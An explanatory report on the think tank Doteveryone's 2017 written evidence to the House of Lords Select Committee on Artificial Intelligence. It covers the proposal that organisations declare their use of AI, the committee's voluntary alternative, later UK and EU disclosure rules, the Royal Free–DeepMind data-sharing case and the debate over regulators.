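# Doteveryone's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

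## The inquiry and Doteveryone's part in it

Doteveryone was a small London think tank, active from 2015 to 2020, that campaigned for what it called responsible technology. In September 2017 it sent written evidence to an inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had thirteen members from the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The inquiry ended in April 2018 with *AI in the UK*, a report of about 180 pages that cites Doteveryone's evidence in its footnotes as AIC0148. Doteveryone wanted the law or a regulator to make organisations declare when they use AI. The committee quoted this proposal but asked industry to set up a voluntary arrangement instead.

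### What a Lords committee can do

A select committee of the House of Lords takes evidence on a subject the House sets, and publishes conclusions and recommendations. It cannot legislate or order a minister, a regulator or a company to do anything. By convention the Government sends a formal reply, which in this case came in June 2018. The House may then debate the report, as it did on 19 November 2018, seven months after publication. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Lord St John of Bletso, who had sat on the committee, called it "ad hoc", the term for a committee that the House sets up for one inquiry and that ends when it has reported.

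To get the law changed, Doteveryone therefore had to persuade the committee, which then had to persuade those with the power to change it. The committee could also seek action from people outside government. When the inquiry opened, its chairman, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, said in UK Parliament's *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?* (2017) that he wanted practical recommendations "to Government and others". Industry came to be among those others.

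The House set up the committee on 29 June 2017, asked it to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society, and gave it until 31 March 2018 to report. The committee adopted the Government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating, and added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. Unless it said otherwise, it considered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The evidence is therefore about the AI of 2017, including customer-service chatbots, software that sets prices and software that helps to make decisions about people. One of the five questions that guided the committee's work was how to engage the public responsibly.

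### The call for evidence

The committee published its questions on 19 July 2017 and closed the call on 6 September, exactly seven weeks later. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) put eleven questions under seven headings, from the pace of technical change to lessons from other countries. Several fell squarely within Doteveryone's interests:

- Question 5 asked whether anyone should try to improve the public's understanding of AI and engagement with it, and how.
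- Question 7 asked what to do about the data-based monopolies of some large corporations, and how to manage data for the public good.
- Question 9 asked when it is acceptable for an AI system to lack transparency, the problem that the committee called "black boxing".
- Question 10 asked what role the Government should take, and whether and how to regulate AI.

Nobody had to answer all eleven. The committee did ask for practical examples, and for each respondent's own definition of AI.

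The call for evidence was slightly inconsistent about length. Its first page limited submissions to six sides of A4, but the instructions on its last page described six pages as only "strongly preferred" and allowed more if the author attached a one-page summary. Even the looser limit suited short statements of position better than research reports, which is a reason to be cautious about faulting any single submission for thin argument.

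The same instructions required authors to number their paragraphs, date the document, give a name and say whether they wrote for themselves or for an organisation. The submission then became the property of the committee, which decided whether to accept it as evidence. Authors could publish it separately only after acceptance, and had to note that it had been prepared for the committee. Publication on Parliament's website therefore means that the committee accepted a document as evidence, but does not imply that it agreed with the contents.

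The committee had 207 pieces of written evidence when the House of Lords published its notice *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* in autumn 2017. They included submissions from Microsoft, IBM, the Royal Society, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the governments of Canada and Japan. The final count was 223. Some of the additional submissions presumably arrived after the deadline, since the committee's website told anyone who had missed it to contact the clerk.

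### Doteveryone in 2017

Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, proposed Doteveryone in the BBC's Dimbleby Lecture on 30 March 2015 as a balance to the commercial world of "dot com". It would help people understand the moral and social problems that had come with the internet, and do something about them. According to its closing report, *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020), Doteveryone became a small team that combined research, policy proposals and working prototypes. Lane Fox was executive chair and Rachel Coldicutt was chief executive, with Catherine Miller as interim chief executive at the end. On 28 May 2020 Doteveryone announced that it was closing, saying that the debate it had set out to start was now under way. Its research passed to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and its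 tools for companies went to the Open Data Institute.

Two strands of Doteveryone's work in 2017 are relevant to its evidence. It experimented with a label, similar to the Fairtrade mark, to help consumers identify technology products that deserved their trust. It gave up the idea after testing it, because digital products change with each update. It also campaigned for "digital understanding", by which it meant knowing the consequences of using the internet rather than being able to use it. On 7 September 2017, the day after the call for evidence closed, Lane Fox opened a debate in the Lords on the case for greater digital understanding at every level of society.

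People tend to remember Doteveryone for later work. In 2018 it published *People, Power and Technology*, its first national survey of digital attitudes, and in October of that year it published its plan for a new public body, an Office for Responsible Technology. Neither had been published when the committee was taking evidence, so they are not a reliable guide to what AIC0148 contains.

Lane Fox sat in the Lords but was not one of the inquiry's thirteen members. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, whom Doteveryone listed as a trustee in 2020, sent the committee her own evidence (AIC0072). The committee cites it separately from Doteveryone's, so a point credited to Harding does not necessarily reflect Doteveryone's view. The closing report lists Google.org, BT, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the UK Parliament among Doteveryone's funders over the five years. It gives no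 dates or amounts, so it does not show who was funding the organisation in September 2017.

### Written evidence only

The committee also questioned 57 people in person between October and December 2017, in 22 sessions that were nearly always public, and published the transcripts. Doteveryone did not give oral evidence. The report's alphabetical list of witnesses gives it an evidence number but no session, and the table of contents of the *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, which lists each session under the name of every participant, has no entry for it. The report's footnotes cite an answer given in a session with a Q and a number, and a submission such as AIC0148 with the words "written evidence".

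The difference matters because an oral witness has to defend a claim. On 28 November 2017 Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, suggested that government bodies deserved some credit for the country's defences against computer viruses. Viscount Ridley asked whether it was the Government or Apple that had protected him. "A bit of both," Briers replied, adding that political pressure probably encouraged firms like Apple to patch their systems. Doteveryone had no oral session in this inquiry, so nobody questioned it on the record about any gaps in its proposal for declarations of AI use, and it had no chance to fill them in person.

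The committee took oral evidence on related subjects from other witnesses. Citizens Advice and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, answered questions about consumers. The Open Data Institute, the Open Rights Group and Privacy International answered questions about data, and a panel that included the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter discussed public engagement. Some of these witnesses appear alongside Doteveryone in the report, where readers can easily forget that members had questioned them but had only read Doteveryone's evidence.

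Two other appearances are easy to mistake for evidence to this committee. In October 2017 a Doteveryone representative addressed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers with no power to conduct an official inquiry for either House. The text of the address, *Evidence around inequality for APPG AI*, covers inequality and the handling of public data, and describes the occasion as an "evidence session". On 8 May 2018, three weeks after the AI committee's report was published, Coldicutt gave oral evidence to the Lords Communications Committee for a separate inquiry. Both statements are good evidence of what Doteveryone thought at the time, but neither is a substitute for its submission to the AI committee.

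### Where the report cites AIC0148

The committee cites the submission in its chapters on public engagement and on data, at paragraphs 55, 64 and 66.

| Paragraph | Subject | How the committee uses AIC0148 | Other witnesses in the same footnote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | Telling people when they are dealing with AI | Names Doteveryone in the text and quotes it | None |
| 64 | The concentration of wealth and power in a few technology corporations | Footnote only, in support of a view quoted from Richard Susskind | Richard Susskind, Michael Wooldridge, the Royal Academy of Engineering, Transport Systems Catapult |
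| 66 | Datasets held by the Government and public institutions | Footnote only, as one of "some witnesses" | Braintree, Bikal, the Charities Aid Foundation, Mercedes Bunz, the Royal Society |

The first of these corresponds most closely to question 5 in the call for evidence, and the other two to question 7.

The citations differ greatly in importance. At paragraph 55 the committee attributes a specific proposal to Doteveryone, and it is the passage's only example of a requirement to declare the use of AI. At paragraph 64 the committee quotes Susskind, a writer on technology and the professions, and cites Doteveryone to help show that his view is widely held. At paragraph 66 it observes that public bodies also hold a great deal of data, and the other five witnesses in the note would be enough to support this. The footnotes to paragraphs 64 and 66 show that Doteveryone's evidence touched on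 the subject of each paragraph in a way the committee thought relevant, but they are too brief to show what Doteveryone recommended.

Even the strongest of the three is weak evidence of influence. A committee may cite a submission only to illustrate a range of opinion or to support something its members already believed. Showing that the submission changed anyone's mind would require evidence that a draft changed, a member's statement to that effect, or at least a recommendation that follows the witness's proposal and differs from what everyone else was asking for. Paragraph 55 does not meet the last of these conditions, because the committee went on to recommend a voluntary scheme. Doteveryone's evidence may still have helped to put disclosure on the agenda, but several other witnesses had raised it too.

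Doteveryone may also have influenced the report without being cited. At paragraph 41 the committee names seven sources, including Baroness Harding, for the claim that the public often has inaccurate impressions of AI. Doteveryone is not among them, although public understanding was its cause that month. In its conclusion on the subject, at paragraph 58, the committee hopes that people will benefit from clearer information and "greater digital understanding", the phrase Lane Fox had used in the Lords chamber in September 2017. The members may have taken it from her debate, from AIC0148 or from ordinary usage, but the paragraph has no footnote giving a source.

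## Whether organisations should have to say when they use AI

Doteveryone wanted organisations that deal with the public through AI to tell people where and how they use it, much as they already announce CCTV cameras and recorded telephone calls. It also said they should be ready to explain in plain terms what the AI does and what results it produces. The committee gave this proposal one sentence, at paragraph 55, in a passage about the chatbots that had begun to replace human staff in online customer service. That sentence presents the declaration as a requirement, but it is unclear whether anyone could compel the explanation, or whether the duty would extend beyond chatbots to systems such as software that scores loan applications.

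The comparison with CCTV makes the idea easy to grasp. A camera sign is a few words long and hangs where the filming happens, and people can understand it without knowing how a camera works. A recorded message at the start of a telephone call gives the caller a chance to hang up. The comparison is weaker for AI because the term is so broad. Everybody knows what a camera is, but "AI" in 2017 covered email filters and route planners as well as systems that judged people, and customers would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on all of them. Sir David Spiegelhalter broadly supported telling consumers about AI, but warned the committee that it might be hard to define for the purpose. Doteveryone was also asking for more information than camera signs provide, since they don't cover what happens to the film.

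The committee did not report Doteveryone's reasons, but Doteveryone's other statements suggest some. In its October 2017 address to the parliamentary group on AI, Doteveryone called automated decisions a particular risk for people who are less able to see, assess and correct the information that organisations hold about them. People who do not know that software made a decision have little reason to look for errors in the data it used. Doteveryone also campaigned for digital understanding, which its *People Power and Technology* (April 2018) said included "questioning and shaping" technological change. Declaring the use of AI fits that aim because it gives people something to question, even if they have not studied computer science.

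### Trust or judgement

Witnesses broadly agreed that the public knew little about how AI worked, but they disagreed about why that mattered. The committee relied on a survey for the Royal Society, published in April 2017. In it, 89% of respondents knew of at least one of eight applications of machine learning (software that learns from data), but only 9% had heard the term, and 3% said they knew a fair amount or a great deal about it.

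Many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting for public alarm about AI, and feared a repeat of the hostility to genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s. The companies behind those crops had struggled to show consumers what they would gain, and people concluded that large corporations would take most of the benefit. AI seemed open to the same reaction because the public would not see many of its efficiency gains. Innovate UK, Transport Systems Catapult and Malcolm Fisk therefore wanted public engagement to build trust. The concern went beyond self-interest, as John Naughton and Toby Walsh thought that alarm about superintelligence was distracting people from more immediate risks.

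Other witnesses objected that some AI would not deserve trust. Ozlem Ulgen, Julian Huppert and Spiegelhalter said people need to be able to judge for themselves when someone may be using AI to deceive them. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič partly blamed public confusion on scientists who, to win grants, exaggerated what AI could do. The historian David Edgerton warned Parliament and the Government against trying to make people "embrace changes that are dictated from above", and wanted them to offer people choices instead.

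If declaring the use of AI is meant to build trust, a notice that puts customers off has failed, but on Edgerton's view it may have succeeded. The Royal Society's *Data governance public engagement review*, which draws together studies of public opinion, found that people who know more about how data is collected and used tend to change their behaviour and protect themselves. A company therefore has a commercial reason not to disclose its use of AI, especially where its customers would object most. At paragraph 50 the committee said that the Government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI, and should explain the risks while building public confidence. It did not then ask whether companies would volunteer information that might lose them customers.

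### What to tell people

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) doubted that most people would ever understand in detail how AI works, and did not think they needed to. Its written evidence to the inquiry, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with computers, which people use sensibly without being able to name the parts. The ICO expected only a few experts to understand the mathematics of an algorithm. It preferred to tell people who was processing their data, for what purpose and with what consequences.

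Doteveryone wanted an explanation of "functions" as well as outcomes, but it also wanted plain terms, so the difference between the two explanations may be small. That difference matters most after a decision has gone against someone. "This system may affect whether you get a loan" doesn't help a person dispute a refusal, because it only describes a consequence. The ICO expected the gap in understanding between organisations and the public to widen, and thought that people might need experts to help them use their rights.

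The regulator's view of the declaration itself was close to Doteveryone's. It observed that people cannot use their rights over automated decisions unless they know that an organisation is making such decisions. It received very few complaints about them, and conceded that this might show either responsible use or public ignorance. It also warned of "consent fatigue", the weariness people feel when websites repeatedly ask them to accept cookies. Declarations do not ask for consent, but people could tire of them in the same way.

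Colin Griffiths of Citizens Advice took a similar view. When the chairman asked whether companies should tell people that a product contains AI, he said it would help to have some information about how companies had arrived at a result or a price. But he was wary of the industry's habit of answering every problem with more consumer education, and he wanted basic standards and a clear route to redress when a company blamed the machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for openness about software that varies prices, which retailers were increasingly using to set each customer's price according to what that customer would pay. The journalist Joanna Goodman and academics at the University of Westminster asked for the most detail. They wanted legal services to say what kind of AI they use, how it works, and whether and at what stage a human takes part.

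The Market Research Society suggested a mark that consumers would recognise, and Deloitte and Future Intelligence agreed. People can read a familiar symbol faster than a paragraph of text. However, a plain declaration is less affected by the product updates that caused Doteveryone's own trust mark to fail, because it covers only the use of AI and not the product's quality.

Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority was sceptical. He told the committee that a small blue triangle marks tailored adverts on websites, but that he had not known it was there, or what it meant, until he learned about it through his job. Firms might sign up to such a scheme, he said, but its value was questionable unless consumers understood the symbol. He added that he was straying slightly outside his expertise. He called the triangle the "AdSense" logo, but AdSense is a Google advertising service, and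 the scheme that uses the triangle is AdChoices. The committee repeated the name "AdSense" at paragraph 54 but referred to AdChoices in its recommendation.

### Why voluntary?

Much of the committee's reasoning resembled Doteveryone's. The committee thought that people should be told, in clear and non-technical language and "at the point of interaction", relevant information about the part AI plays in significant or sensitive decisions about them. Without it, people would find it hard to see why a company made them a different offer from their neighbours, to tell whether they were being treated fairly, or to challenge a decision. Yet at paragraph 59 the committee asked industry to lead through voluntary mechanisms. It wanted the AI Council, an industry body that did not yet exist, to work out the details and learn from the "largely ineffective" AdChoices scheme.

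The committee dropped the compulsion in Doteveryone's proposal and also shifted the focus from chatbots to decisions. Doteveryone's proposal appears among remarks about people dealing with chatbots, whereas the committee's recommendation concerns significant decisions. The committee's scheme would therefore cover a program that scores loan applications, even though the customer never talks to it, but would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times, because it makes no significant decision.

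The chapter gives no reason for preferring a voluntary scheme, and AdChoices is an awkward example because it is itself a voluntary industry scheme. The chapter's only evidence that AdChoices had failed is Hayter's recollection, and he cited no study. If he was right that people had overlooked its triangle symbol, they would overlook a compulsory one just as easily. An industry body could learn from this and write a clear sentence instead, but it could not make reluctant firms join. A retailer that charges each customer as much as possible has little reason to say so. The committee wanted people to be able to detect just this kind of treatment, so on this point its own premises favour Doteveryone's remedy.

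There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary scheme, although the committee did not make it here. AI was hard to define, and the committee believed AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage. New European data protection rules, due to apply in May 2018, would already oblige organisations to disclose some automated decisions. An industry scheme could have tried out different wordings before Parliament fixed one in law. But such a trial needs a date for judging the results and a plan in case it fails, and the recommendation has neither.

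The committee was much stricter about explanations than about disclosure. At paragraph 105 it said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Lenders would therefore need to have an explanation available for their customers, but would not have to tell them that they had used such a system.

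The UK Government asked even less of business. In its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), it promised to raise the matter with the AI Council, but for the time being left individual businesses to decide "whether and in what way" to inform consumers. It said it would consult industry and regulators on any future regulatory requirement. It relied mainly on the Data Protection Act 2018, which contained safeguards for decisions that software makes alone. The most specific safeguard it described was notice of the decision, followed by 21 days to ask for reconsideration, but it said this applied to automated decisions "required by law", which do not include an ordinary commercial refusal of credit.

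### A refused loan

Suppose a customer applies online for a loan and the lender's software refuses it within seconds, using a borrowing history from a credit reference agency.

| | Doteveryone's duty | The committee's scheme | UK data protection law, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the lender tell the customer? | Yes, if the duty reaches beyond chatbots | No, but a lender that joins would do so | Yes, if software alone makes the decision |
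| What if an employee properly reviews the refusal? | The duty still applies | The scheme still applies | The special rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| What explanation is due? | What the AI does and its outcome, in plain terms | How AI contributed, in non-technical language | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences |
| Can the customer have a person reconsider? | Paragraph 55 mentions no such right | The recommendation mentions no such right | Yes |

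Under the duty Doteveryone proposed, the customer would learn from the application page that AI assesses applications. If they asked for more detail, the lender might tell them that the system compares applicants with past borrowers, and that two missed payments counted heavily against them. The customer could learn much the same under the committee's scheme, but only if the lender had chosen to take part.

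The law gives the customer more power, but in a narrower set of cases. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. When a significant decision involves no meaningful human judgement, the organisation must give the person information about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. The human may still reach the same decision, as the ICO noted about the earlier version of this right, using the example of a refused loan.

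These rules apply to automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. In a written answer of 26 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra called the data protection framework "technology-neutral". The lender therefore avoids Spiegelhalter's problem of defining AI, but the customer may never see the word "AI". If an employee gives real consideration to the software's recommendation before refusing the loan, the lender has to give only the general account of its data use required of every organisation. Doteveryone's declaration would still cover such cases, which may well be common.

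Few customers would guess that AI had been involved. *How do people feel about AI?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents carried out in October and November 2024. The sample came from a randomly recruited panel, the response rate was 62%, and the results were weighted to match the population. In the survey, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars and 90% of police facial recognition, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The researchers did not ask whether people had personal experience of these systems, because respondents would probably find it difficult to say.

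As in 2017, people knew about the AI they could see or read about, although the two surveys asked different questions and cannot show a trend. This finding supports notices at the point of decision over general education. An earlier Doteveryone survey, of 2,000 people online and 500 by telephone, also supports this. Doteveryone reported in 2018 that only a third of the public knew that companies had collected data people had not actively chosen to share.

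People say they want more than notice. In the 2024 survey, 61% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they would be more comfortable with AI if they had information about how it had made a decision about them, while 65% said the same of appeal procedures and 72% of laws and regulation. These answers record what people expect would reassure them, but don't show that anyone would read a notice. Doteveryone's last survey is another reason for caution. According to Computer Weekly's *British public largely distrustful of technology companies, says report*, it found in 2020 that people understood more about technology and the use of their data, yet still felt powerless and were increasingly resigned to how companies behaved.

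### Later disclosure rules

The AI Council did not produce the scheme the committee asked for. The Government appointed its members in 2019, and its main publication, the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, advised ministers on research, skills, data and public trust. The Government disbanded the council in 2023.

Rules for the public sector have gone further. In 2021 the Government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. Baroness Lloyd called it the Government's "primary mechanism" for informing people about the use of data in AI systems, in a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that deal with the public directly, so it applies to both the kind of decisions the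 committee discussed and the chatbots Doteveryone discussed. Government policy, rather than statute, has required central departments to use it since 2024.

The records go on a public website. Journalists can search them, but unlike a CCTV sign, they inform a benefit claimant only if the claimant already knows they exist. They are still better than leaving people to discover the use of AI by investigation. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it took the campaign group Privacy International to uncover, in 2019, an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to select people for fraud investigations.

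The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Of these rules, this comes closest to Doteveryone's proposal as the committee reported it. The Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires lenders to tell applicants that they use such a system, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The Act does not govern a British lender's dealings with customers in Britain.

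At least one member of the committee has since moved towards Doteveryone's position. In *AI-generated Public Services*, Lord Holmes of Richmond asked a minister to agree that public services should label AI wherever they use it, "so that everybody is aware of that fact". His 2023 private member's bill would have required anyone supplying a product or service involving AI to label it, but it did not become law. He was still calling for an AI regulation Bill in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

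## Who can hold AI to account: data, public bodies and regulators

Telling people that an organisation uses AI helps them only if someone can act on their complaints, which takes knowledge of the system and power over whoever runs it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence drew on Doteveryone's submission (AIC0148) for this subject too. Besides the three paragraphs already listed, the committee cites it at paragraphs 292 and 414, on a London hospital's agreement with the AI company DeepMind and the caution about sharing data that followed.

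### Who holds the data

Susskind described, at paragraph 64, a concentration of wealth and power in companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Tencent. Several witnesses explained it as a loop in which a company with many customers collects more data, machine learning uses the data to improve the service, and the better service attracts more customers. Start-ups struggle to enter the loop because they need a working service to attract the customers who would supply the data.

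Some witnesses denied that there was a problem. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that customers who give their data to one company can give it again to another, but this is little help to a start-up with no customers. The Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, argued more convincingly that raw data has no intrinsic value and that companies create the value through their skill in processing it. However, the largest technology companies also have plenty of that skill. In its October 2017 address to the parliamentary group on AI, Doteveryone said that the biggest users of AI were those with the most expertise, data and computer hardware. These were largely private companies solving private-sector problems, and Doteveryone feared that care and education might gain little in the near term.

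The committee shared the concern about concentration and, at paragraph 129, urged the Government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review the big technology companies' use and possible monopolisation of data. The CMA later studied online platforms and digital advertising, and Doteveryone's *Response to Competition and Markets Authority Consultation* (2020) commented on its interim report. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA stronger powers over the largest digital firms.

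Public institutions have valuable data of their own (paragraph 66). The National Health Service (NHS) holds some of the world's largest collections of health records, and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, has detailed data on land, buildings and roads. The committee quoted an estimate of £1.8 billion for the direct value of public sector data and at least £6.8 billion for its wider benefits. But many NHS records were still on paper, and Ordnance Survey said it was short of processing power. Public bodies often needed outside help to use their data, so they had to agree terms with companies.

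Witnesses disagreed about those terms. Research Councils UK, which represented the public funders of research, wanted publicly funded research data to be available with as few restrictions as possible. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought it perverse to give unique NHS data to companies that might then hold the NHS "to ransom" when selling it the resulting products. Doteveryone's October address is closer to Lynch's view. It concerns personal data, which public bodies cannot simply publish, and calls for terms of access that reflect the data's possible future value. Doteveryone wanted the result to be "shared public value not private wealth centralisation".

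### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust began working with DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Together they developed Streams, an app to help clinicians diagnose acute kidney injury. The trust gave DeepMind personal data on about 1.6 million patients for a trial of the app, and received five years' free use in return for testing it. The ICO investigated and ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it handed over the data.

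Doteveryone said the case exemplified public bodies' lack of competence in negotiating AI agreements with private companies, the potential harm to privacy and public trust, and the giving away of valuable public data "for free" (quoted by the committee at paragraph 292).

The ICO's ruling directly supports the point about privacy. "For free" is an exaggeration, since the trust got the use of an app. It is unclear whether that was a fair exchange for access to 1.6 million records, and the ICO ruled on data protection, not value for money. As the committee pointed out, Streams was not an AI system, so the case is evidence about how public bodies share data rather than how algorithms fail. It also shows that a public body is likely to take the blame when it shares data with a company. The ICO ruled against the hospital, which was legally responsible for its patients' data, even though DeepMind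 belonged to a much larger and richer organisation.

Doteveryone made the same points in almost the same words in its October address, so the address is probably a fair guide to the thinking behind this part of the submission. The address also proposes remedies, which may or may not have been in AIC0148. In the short term, Doteveryone wanted public bodies to coordinate their data and AI contracts and learn from one another's good and bad deals. Its example was local councils buying chatbots. If each negotiates separately with the same supplier, the total cost is likely to be higher, there are more chances to make a mistake, and the supplier gets better at negotiating each time. Doteveryone suggested that the Government explore making such contracts centrally, because skilled negotiators were scarce.

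In the longer term, Doteveryone wanted the public sector to recruit AI specialists, and leaders who understood AI, so that it would not have to rely on corporations to get value from public data. This expertise would also help in negotiations, because it is hard to price a dataset without knowing what a company could build with it. Doteveryone admitted that the near-term costs were "not insignificant" but said the economic benefits would justify them. It gave no figures for either.

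Several health witnesses described the same problem to the committee in person. Nicola Perrin, who led an initiative on patient data at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, confirmed that NHS trusts were making separate arrangements with different companies. Julian Huppert, who chaired an independent panel reviewing DeepMind's health work, called the system "very chaotic". Sobia Raza of the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, thought a more coordinated approach would strengthen the NHS's position in negotiations. She added that national data would reflect a more varied population than one hospital's patients, which should make the resulting tools more accurate.

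A single negotiator could have drawbacks. Perrin also said that the datasets varied greatly in their worth and in their suitability for different uses, so a standard contract might fit few of them. A central team could make the same mistake for every hospital. Not everyone thought that the NHS should bargain hard. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, opposed any "monetary barrier" to data access because he wanted innovators to be able to fail cheaply.

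The committee accepted much of Doteveryone's analysis. It criticised the "piecemeal" deals between hospitals and AI developers (paragraph 301) and asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018 (paragraph 302). It recommended that the ICO and the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, help public bodies to value their data and negotiate fair agreements (paragraph 88). It also wanted the ICO to have powers to review the terms of significant agreements.

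This is much closer to what Doteveryone wanted than the voluntary scheme for declaring AI use was. The committee did not recommend central negotiation, so each hospital would still have to make its own deal, but with better advice and a regulator able to check the terms. Doteveryone also has a better claim to influence here, because the committee quoted its criticism at length and then made recommendations in line with it. But Perrin, Huppert and Raza had made similar criticisms, and the committee does not credit any witness in paragraph 88 or paragraph 301. In July 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care announced a national centre to give NHS organisations commercial and legal advice on data agreements, which was closer still to Doteveryone's October proposal.

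The case had also made some organisations too cautious. At paragraph 414, the committee cited Doteveryone and three other witnesses as saying that some public services were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable. The committee proposed a voluntary "AI code" for public and private organisations, built on five broad principles. An outside body such as the new Centre could check that organisations kept to the code, and might withdraw its approval from the worst offenders. The committee thought the code could in time become the basis for legislation.

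### Existing regulators or a new one?

In chapter 9 the committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It thought existing sector regulators were best placed to judge how any later rules would affect their industries, and it asked the Government's new Office for AI to work with the Centre to find gaps in the law. This discussion, at paragraphs 372 to 387, does not cite Doteveryone, so it does not show what AIC0148 said about regulators or redress. Any agreement between the two is not evidence that Doteveryone influenced the committee.

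The case for relying on existing regulators is that most AI is part of a product or service that somebody already regulates. A financial regulator knows what unfair lending looks like and does not have to start again when software makes the decision. A law about AI in general would also have to define AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned that some companies might escape such a law by no longer calling their systems AI. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, shared industry's preference for existing regulators. He feared that a new regulator would overlap with many others, and preferred to make the existing ones "AI informed".

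On the other side, Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wanted an independent body to examine algorithms on legal and technical grounds. ORBIT, an observatory for responsible research in computing, wanted a regulator that could enforce standards. The law firm Bristows said that strong regulation had helped the public trust aviation.

Perhaps the best argument for a new body is that AI does not always fall within one sector. A hiring tool may raise questions of data protection, employment law and discrimination at once, and a rejected applicant cannot be expected to know which regulator to approach. The committee partly conceded this at paragraph 368, saying that the public must know where to take complaints about AI that were not about data, but it did not say where.

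Carnegie UK (2024), a charitable foundation, later made a different argument to a Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The foundation defended the precautionary principle, under which regulators protect people while evidence of harm is still coming in. Waiting for proof can leave people unprotected for years, especially when companies control much of the evidence. But precaution alone does not tell a regulator which uses of AI to restrict. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had faced the same problem in 2017, when few of the witnesses who wanted regulation could say what it should contain.

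The committee's preference for existing regulators makes sense only if they can do the work. Without staff who can examine an AI system, they would in practice be leaving AI to the companies. The committee recognised that the extra burden "may be substantial", and recommended taking advice from the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, on whether regulators had enough money. It was particularly concerned about the ICO. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said it felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car" to prepare for the new data protection law while giving advice on it.

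The only sum the committee mentioned in this discussion was £10 million for a Regulators' Pioneer Fund, announced in the autumn 2017 Budget. The fund was meant to help regulators find innovative ways of getting products and services to market. The committee welcomed it without distinguishing this work, which may be worthwhile, from investigating complaints.

### Doteveryone's alternative

Soon afterwards, on 8 May 2018, Doteveryone's chief executive, Rachel Coldicutt, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications that Doteveryone was "pretty unambiguously in favour of regulation" (*The internet*, 2018, transcript). She did not think self-regulation would be enough, and she was wary of leaving the whole task to the Government. She wanted an independent body that understood technology and that people could turn to. More than 60% of the people Doteveryone had surveyed thought there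 should be a consumer body for the internet.

Coldicutt distinguished between big technology companies, emerging technology and the public sector's own technology, and said that each needed a slightly different approach. She also reported a "school of thought" that every algorithm should have a named person responsible for its parameters. That would be one way to stop organisations blaming the machine, although she did not say whether Doteveryone supported the idea.

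Coldicutt was sceptical of relying on individuals to protect themselves. Another witness, Julian Coles, suggested that companies should let users find out with one click how their search engines and news feeds work. Coldicutt replied that hardly anyone would look, and that the information would be "cosmetic". Her reply is slightly at odds with Doteveryone's earlier request for plain explanations of AI, though people may be more interested in an explanation when a decision has just gone against them. She suggested Public Health England, the agency that then looked after the health of the whole population, as a better model. A digital equivalent would protect people without requiring each of them to understand the technology.

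In October 2018 Doteveryone turned these ideas into a plan in *Regulating for Responsible Technology*. Its proposed Office for Responsible Technology would have helped existing regulators build expertise rather than replacing them, gathered evidence about the effects of technology, and supported people seeking redress. Doteveryone was therefore closer to the AI committee than Coldicutt's evidence in May might suggest, since both wanted existing regulators to keep their roles. However, the committee relied on new bodies inside or close to government to support those regulators, whereas Doteveryone wanted an independent body that would also help people seek redress.

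The plan had drawbacks. It would have created another body, when Perrin had already complained to the AI committee about a "proliferation of different bodies". An office that supports other regulators also cannot make up for powers they lack. Even so, in March 2019 the Communications Committee recommended a similar body, a "Digital Authority" to coordinate regulators. The Government did not set up either body.

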